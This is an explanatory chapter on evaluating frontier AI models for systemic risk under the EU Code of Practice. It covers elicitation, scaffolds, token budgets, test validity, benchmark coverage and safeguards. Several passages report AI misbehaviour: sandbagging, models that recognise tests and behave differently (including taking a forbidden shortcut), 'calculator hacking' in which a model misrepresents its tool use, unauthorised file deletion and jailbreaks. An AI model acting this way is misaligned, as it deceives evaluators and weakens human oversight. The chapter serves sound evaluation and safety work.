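Improving the prompt takes fewer resources than any other form of elicitation. On simple tests, it now makes little difference. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes running the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, with different prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Prompts matter more when the model has to act over many steps. Improving them takes mostly staff time, but testers risk tuning the prompt to the test questions and getting a score that would not carry over to other tasks.

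Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can remove refusals and may bring out abilities that the model withholds, which makes it useful against sandbagging. But testers need suitable training examples, and these are sensitive when the task is dangerous. The fine-tuned version also has few safeguards and would be valuable to a thief. Fine-tuning may also teach the model something new, in which case a high score overstates what the model could do before. That matters less if Brenholt lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes its parameters, because attackers could then fine-tune it in the same way.

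A model may be unable to do a task without the right tools. Brenholt's chat assistant, for example, had no command line for its hacking tasks. Providing tools is expensive because the tester has to build a closed environment in which they work properly and the model cannot do damage. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the infrastructure. The connection to the model can matter as much as the tools, and a tester who does not know this could mistake a software problem for a weak model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that results on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and a standard one.

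### Scaffolding

The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. More elaborate scaffolds separate planning, acting and checking. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in Python software, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models it retested after upgrading its own scaffold in February 2026 improved significantly.

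*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison, covering five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model used three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had different tools, so scaffolding may not explain the whole gap. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less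 on their scaffold.

However, there is good evidence that commercial coding tools do not always outperform general scaffolds. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given probability. The commercial tools did no better than METR's own general scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

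Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with another scaffold, but showed no measurable gain on METR's tasks, most likely because the benefit depends on the task and on how good the other scaffold already was. A provider therefore cannot test with one scaffold and apply a standard correction to estimate results with others. Brenholt should test the coding agent with its real scaffold to learn about the product, and with the best available scaffold to learn what an attacker could achieve.

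Even tests that use the real scaffold may not reproduce real use. Commercial coding tools are designed for a person to check in from time to time, but METR's tests had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Brenholt's agent can also run for hours unattended, so the tests should include runs both with and without a simulated customer.

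Tuning a scaffold takes skilled labour. METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks on it for two models, according to Starace. But a good scaffold can be cheaper to run than a weaker one. HAL lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code and $169 with the weaker CORE-Agent.

### Computing power at inference

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much ability these limits hide. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over a typical budget.

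| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
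| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Computing power may still matter in software engineering despite the small gains there, since typical software tests already have large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

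Small token budgets are especially misleading in tests of cyber offence. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, current frontier models have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14 hours. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models in one cyber test were still improving when they reached that limit.

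Longer tasks need more computing. AISI estimates that an hour of skilled human work corresponds to millions of tokens, and a week's work to billions. In Brenholt's first scenario, the agent has to find an unknown flaw in a widely used program, which could take an expert weeks. If the test stopped after 10 million tokens, the model would probably fail even if it had the ability.

More computing does not always help. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where the model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Since nobody can reliably tell in advance whether it will help, Brenholt should plot the score against the budget and keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. If it has to stop sooner, it should treat the last score as a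 lower bound on what the model can do.

At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid only about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. But success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost twice as much as the one before. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for an attacker who wants value for money, but a well-funded attacker may spend beyond it for a single important success.

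### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again after a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the example of Brenholt Mini, which succeeds in 5% of attempts at its hacking tasks, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

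This calculation can go wrong in several ways. One is that success rates may differ widely between tasks even when they average 5%. Suppose that Mini always solves 5 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 95. Its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts solve no more tasks than one attempt would. With a 5% average and independent attempts at each task, Mini can be expected to solve at most 64% of the tasks in 20 attempts, and fewer if its success rate varies between tasks.

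McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 42% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam in one long run, and 61% with the same total budget split into ten shorter runs. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, ten short runs would have solved about 90%, even if each had only half the long run's success rate. The actual figure was lower because some questions were evidently far beyond the models, however often they tried. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

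Attempts within a single run are even less independent, because a model tends to return to its earlier answer. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating itself, and very few ended because it ran out of tokens. An attacker who wants fresh ideas would therefore do better to start new sessions, and a tester imitating an attacker should do the same.

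In practice, a failed break-in may also alert a hospital's security staff or lead Brenholt to close the account, which makes later attempts harder. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The person making the attempts must also be able to recognise success. Someone who runs an exploit soon knows whether it works, whereas someone with 20 versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not.

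The same calculation magnifies measurement error. If Brenholt ran a task 20 times and saw one success, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts could be anything from 2.5% to more than 99%. With 20 successes in 400 runs, the interval for the rate would narrow to roughly 3% to 8%. A provider that relies on a low success rate therefore needs many runs to establish it.

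### Resources and proportionate effort

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluation teams must have. They need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which the appendix illustrates with a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work. They also need:

- **Access** to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
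- **Information** such as the system prompt (the standing instructions), relevant training data and earlier results.
- **Time**, with at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power** for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- **Staff and engineering support**, partly to find software faults and refusals that would lower the scores artificially.

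Testing costs rise quickly with the number of model versions, scaffolds and attempts. Running 71 cyber tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 at AISI's average price. In an invented test plan where Brenholt tests five versions, each with three scaffolds and 20 attempts per task, it would need 21,300 runs and about $213,000. That is still modest compared with the resources of the attackers described in the glossary, which defines them for the separate purpose of protecting models against theft. Those attackers have the equivalent of about ten professionals, several months and up to €1 million. But cyber offence is only one of the risks, and some other tests need human participants.

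In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much effort a regulator can legally demand. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires the regulator's measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it yields enough information about the risk. To do so, it should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous. It is necessary if every less burdensome evaluation would be less effective. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit, given the model's risk and the provider's capacity.

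They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. To test whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. If the model passes, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

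This approach is sensible, but it works only if the test that saves compute also makes the task easier. HonestCyberEval does this by giving the model a hint. A small token budget also saves compute, but it makes the task harder, so failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Brenholt could reasonably use the hinted test to decide whether the chat assistant needs more scrutiny, but a run with so few tokens would not be a proportionate way to rule out risk from the coding agent. The chapter's recitals support this distinction, because they accept less advanced methods only where these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

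### What developers disclose

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the public documentation of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It found descriptions of elicitation methods for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though these five may still have done such work.

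The results of the three more open developers are hard to compare, partly because they allowed different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for a virology test, OpenAI over 12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 for cybersecurity. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a reported success rate of 23% with 5 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50, assuming the attempts were independent. OpenAI also named fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting without specifying which evaluations used them, so an outsider cannot tell how hard its testers tried on a particular risk. The institute's entries list such techniques, but no entry records whether a test setup matched a product that customers use.

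## Checking whether test results hold outside the test

Good elicitation shows what a model can do in a test. Brenholt also needs to know how its coding agent will behave on customers' computers, where projects are larger, sessions are longer and nobody is grading the work. The Code treats checking whether test results hold in those conditions as part of scientific rigour.

### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

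Under Appendix 3.1, Signatories must give their model evaluations three qualities, which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's web edition defines:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them.
- **External validity** means that the results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.
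- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them.

A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose Brenholt tests whether its coding agent deletes customers' files without permission. If the grading software misses some deletions, the test lacks internal validity. If every task uses a small practice project that contains nothing of value, the result may be accurate and easy to repeat, but it is weak evidence about a customer's project with ten years of files.

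For internal validity, the glossary suggests large samples, significance tests, keeping test questions out of the training data, and closely inspecting what the model did. For reproducibility, it suggests peer review, repetition by independent parties, or giving the AI Office the data and code. Only external validity requires a link from the test to real behaviour, and the suggestions for it are more limited. A provider may document the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from the real-world context.

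The glossary sets no pass mark for external validity, so a provider could accurately describe large differences between a test and real use and still rely on a test that predicts very little. Numerical limits are possible in principle. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for testing whole AI systems, including their prompts, tools and guardrails. The scheme voids a benchmark's result once a measure of contamination (test material in the training data) reaches 0.40, and it gives a system the lowest safety grade if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe. But none of the scheme's overriding limits concerns resemblance to real use, and Raza, Radwan and colleagues have yet to validate it across deployment contexts. A single limit for external validity would also be hard to justify, because an estimate that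 is wrong by a factor of ten may be tolerable when the risk is rude replies but useless when it is attacks on hospitals.

Documentation is more useful if it includes the likely direction of each error. For the file deletion test, Brenholt might write the following (all details are invented):

| In the test | In customers' use | Likely effect on the measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of about 50 files | Projects of thousands of files, some of them undocumented | Too low |
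| Sessions of up to one hour | Sessions that run overnight | Too low |
| A simulated customer who answers every question at once | Customers who are often away | Too low |
| A request to tidy up files in every task | Such requests in few sessions | Too high |

Brenholt can use the table to decide which test to run next, and the AI Office can use it to ask specific questions. Neither can calculate a corrected rate from it, because the errors go in both directions. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the test was meant to examine and what evidence there is that the result is valid. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) spreads its checks over design, implementation, execution and documentation. This is sensible because describing an unrealistic test afterwards does not fix it.

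### What a test without failures can show

Suppose Brenholt runs the agent 300 times and it never deletes a file without permission. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that. When n is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n.

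If customers use the agent a million times a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 unauthorised deletions a day. This is the largest number consistent with the test results, and the true number could be zero.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
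| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used this arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They graded about 100,000 conversations per model at OpenAI, so a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Few tests of agents are that large, because each trial may take hours and need its own practice environment.

The bound also depends on conditions that in practice often matter more than the number of trials. If Brenholt ran each of 30 tasks ten times and the outcome depends only on the task, it has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 10%. If the grader catches only half of all deletions, the bound for 300 trials doubles to 2%.

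Above all, the trials have to be a fair sample of actual use. Suppose that 10% of real sessions run overnight without supervision, that the agent deletes files in 20% of those, and that it never does so otherwise. A test without overnight sessions will find no failures however many trials Brenholt runs, and adding trials will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. The real rate is 2%, or 20,000 deletions a day, which is twice the supposed upper limit.

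Deliberate misuse breaks the condition in another way. The criminals in Brenholt's first scenario would look for requests that get past the agent's safeguards and then repeat them, so a low average failure rate gives little assurance that the agent would resist them.

### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are cheap to run, reproducible and widely quoted by developers. Their main weakness as evidence of systemic risk is that most of them measure something else. To measure this gap, *Bench-2-CoP* reviewed the public documents of five large developers and selected five benchmarks that the developers used, plus the newer Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of these by the capabilities and propensities they test. The researchers then compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the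 whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Capability or propensity | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several modalities | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
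| Using tools | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or conflicting with other AI systems | 0 |

Some of the larger numbers are also misleading. Most of the questions counted as involving several modalities came from a text-only exam and only describe something visual, such as a geometric figure. When the researchers grouped the labels under the Code's four specified risks, 88% of the questions related to harmful manipulation and fewer than 2% to each of the others. But about 94% of the labels under manipulation concern made-up facts or bias, and a wrong answer in a history quiz is not evidence that a companion app could change someone's vote.

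The study has weaknesses. It used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. The missing capability concerns serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights. Some labels also look wrong. The AI judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for academic exam questions. The experts had labelled only 30 questions from that benchmark.

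The choice of benchmarks matters most. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio's biology tests, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use the biology tests. The zeros therefore show only that popular general benchmarks do not cover these risks. Some other tests do, such as the cyber tests in the previous section. Still, a Signatory's Model Report that relied on popular benchmarks would provide almost no information about loss of control.

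### Changing the wording and the setting

Even a benchmark on the right subject may give a different result when the same request is made in another form. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined this for the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades models on the four specified risks. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

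Each item appears first in its published form, which does not count towards the grade because the model may have memorised it. The researchers then reword the item, switch it between formal and casual language, frame it differently (for example, as a question about how one would do something), and ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another AI model writes a setting for the request, with a system prompt, documents and a conversation history. The average score combines the results for these variants. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result.

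Every model's worst-case score was lower than its average score, by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) out of 100. Models with similar averages can also have different worst-case scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but Llama's worst-case score was 36 and Gemma's was 50.

Part of this fall would occur by chance even if wording had no effect. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would average 90 over five variants but answer all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Its worst-case score would therefore be 59, which is 31 points below its average. Asking the original question five times would show how much of the fall comes from chance. The worst case is informative for a provider whether the fall comes from chance or wording, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

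Some variants may also have changed the request. A human rater compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Among the eight sampled rewordings of manipulation items, the rater judged that only half did.

The results for the written settings are the most relevant to products. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86 on the published items and 91 in the settings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52. As with scaffolding, there is no standard way to convert a benchmark score into a score for realistic use. The settings are only AI-generated approximations of products, and Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the settings cannot reproduce the full range of real contexts. Users of the dashboard may not notice such limits. In a survey, 20 of 21 participants said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

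### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

Regulators could also use safety benchmarks earlier, to decide which models need close scrutiny. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and the harmful propensities that safety benchmarks have revealed, because a model below the frontier may still be unusually likely to help with an attack, which a general capability score would not show. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the paper as an external study, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

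All general-purpose models would first take inexpensive capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. To limit costs, only those that exceed a threshold, raise concerns or are intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis would take more demanding tests for specific risks. Expert groups would update the benchmarks about every six months.

Considering intended use as well as capability is better than considering capability alone, because the decision then takes the product into account. But a provider may not know what its API customers use the model for, and the proposal depends on benchmarks that barely exist for two of the four specified risks, manipulation and loss of control. Vanschoren describes tests for both as early-stage. MakeMePay, a manipulation test, has one AI model try to persuade another to hand over money. This measures something about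 persuasion, but not whether the model can persuade a human. The study therefore treats benchmarks as one tool among several and considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable.

### When the model recognises the test

A realistic setting also matters because a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may act differently, for instance by sandbagging. Appendix 1.3 gives the ability to recognise an evaluation as an example of a risky capability.

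Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 with a different set of transcripts, and up to 0.95 for agents.

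Such scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic than other transcripts, and that questions chosen to work well with one model could work poorly with another. These effects can be larger than the differences between the models being studied.

Models also think about being tested without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite findings from 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by a researcher from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the rate for another model rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested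 significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words, so counting such remarks gives too low a figure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the awareness models express in words had a limited effect on their behaviour.

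Evidence on the newest models is less reassuring. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, in which an AI system puts the model into difficult situations. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a reader cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have chosen something slightly different or something dangerous.

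A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate was 7% with an added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task with an unusually blunt announcement.

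Even a moderate difference in behaviour between tests and real use could invalidate the calculation for tests without failures. As an invented example, suppose Brenholt's agent deletes files in 2% of the sessions it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. Suppose it also recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. The measured failure rate would be about 0.12%, while the rate in real use would be about 1.9%. Brenholt would have a 70% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, and would then wrongly conclude that the rate in real use was below 1%. Tests can also overstate the failure rate because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse in a simulation because it believes that nothing there has consequences.

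Providers can directly measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, and other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering such signals. Brenholt could suppress the signal, repeat the test and report the difference. It would have to check that suppressing the signal had not damaged the model in other ways. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's internal workings to do the same.

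### Tests made from real conversations

Another approach is to make the test so similar to real use that there is little to recognise. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built tests from conversations that users had already had with an earlier model. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from a product and remove identifying information.
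2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Have automated graders count each type of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their main forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates.

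The method largely removed the signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In its reasoning, it also wrote unprompted about being in an alignment test in 27% of runs of one set of conventional tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

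When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. Most of the simulation's forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful when behaviour did change, which is also when a provider most needs a warning.

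The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product in the software around the model. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less. This is strong evidence that a model-level test can be very inaccurate when it reproduces users' requests but not the product's software.

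The study also tested the method on only part of one product. The researchers used only conversations from users who had allowed it, and they excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and all conversations with attached files. Brenholt could copy the method for its chat assistant. For the airline's assistant, Brenholt would need the conversations and the airline's permission to use them, and the study does not show how accurate the forecasts would be there.

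Agents are even harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm being studied. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Without extra help, the imitation was poor. An AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart. This result is encouraging for Brenholt's coding agent, but it does not show that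 the simulation predicts failure rates correctly.

Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents as for the rest. These older chats include few long tasks that use tools, so independent researchers have the least evidence about the most autonomous products.

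Real conversations also contain few of the events that matter most for systemic risk. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations also don't show what happens when a model gets new tools. If Brenholt had tested its first coding agent on conversations from the chat assistant, none would have included a command line. Brenholt's cyberattack and election scenarios still need purpose-built tests with skilled people playing the attackers, even though the model may recognise those tests more easily.

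## Testing safeguards inside the model and around it

In the earlier invented example, the helpful-only version of Brenholt's coding agent completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks, and the agent as sold completed 9. If Brenholt releases the agent because of the lower number, its decision depends on the safeguards, and it has to test them as thoroughly as it tested the model.

### How deep the tests must go

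Commitment 5 of the European Commission's text requires Signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life to keep its systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 5.1, these mitigations must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Signatories must also take into account how they release and distribute the model.

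Appendix 3.3 covers the tests. Their breadth and depth must match the extent to which the decision to accept the risk depends on specific mitigations. Signatories have to consider:

- how far the mitigations work as planned
- how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them
- how likely their effectiveness is to change in the future

This sliding scale is sensible. If even the helpful-only version gave no useful help with biological weapons, Brenholt could check the refusals briefly, because the risk would be acceptable without them. It would need to check the safeguards against hacking more thoroughly, because the decision there depends on them. The AI Office can see this dependence in the Model Report, where Signatories must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited.

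Some releases in 2026 depended heavily on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it broadly after significantly strengthening its safeguards. Because the model has these capabilities, the case for releasing it has to rest almost entirely on tests of those safeguards.

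Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a similar judgement about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and released it to the public with biological safeguards.

### Where each safeguard sits

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of mitigations without sorting them. Who controls each one matters most for a product, so the table sorts the main examples by whether they are applied in the model's weights (its learned parameters), in the provider's service or by other actors.

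| Where it sits | Examples in Measure 5.1 | If another company builds the product through an API | If the provider publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Filtering training data; training the model to refuse | Stays, though the customer's instructions or fine-tuning may weaken it | Stays at first, but others can retrain the model to stop refusing; missing knowledge is harder to restore |
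| In the service | Filtering and monitoring inputs and outputs; access for vetted users only | Stays if the provider applies it to every API request | Disappears, unless whoever runs the model rebuilds it |
| With other actors | Tools that others can use to reduce risk; identification and incident monitoring for AI agents | Depends on what that company adopts | Depends on whoever runs the model, and an attacker will leave it out |

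The Code's examples of mitigations don't include the system prompt, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a provider may count it as one. However, each system prompt belongs to a particular product. Brenholt writes one for its own chat assistant, and the airline writes a different one for its website.

The same weights can therefore be well protected in one product and poorly protected in another. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos for beneficial work in those fields.

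Commitment 5 concerns the risks stemming from the model, but if a filter on the provider's servers keeps those risks acceptable, testing the weights alone cannot show this. Brenholt therefore has to test a particular configuration of the product: a named version of the weights, a system prompt, a filter at a given setting and a set of tools. A good result for that configuration is weak evidence about a product that lacks any one of these parts.

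### What two safeguards achieve together

Suppose Brenholt's model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and its filter misses 5% of harmful requests (all figures here are invented). A harmful answer gets through only when both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens for 0.1% of harmful requests (0.02 × 0.05). If the filter misses every request that the model complies with, the rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% for a company that runs the model without the filter, which is 20 times what Brenholt might report if it assumed independence.

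The general formula is:

share that gets through = share the model complies with × share of those that the filter misses

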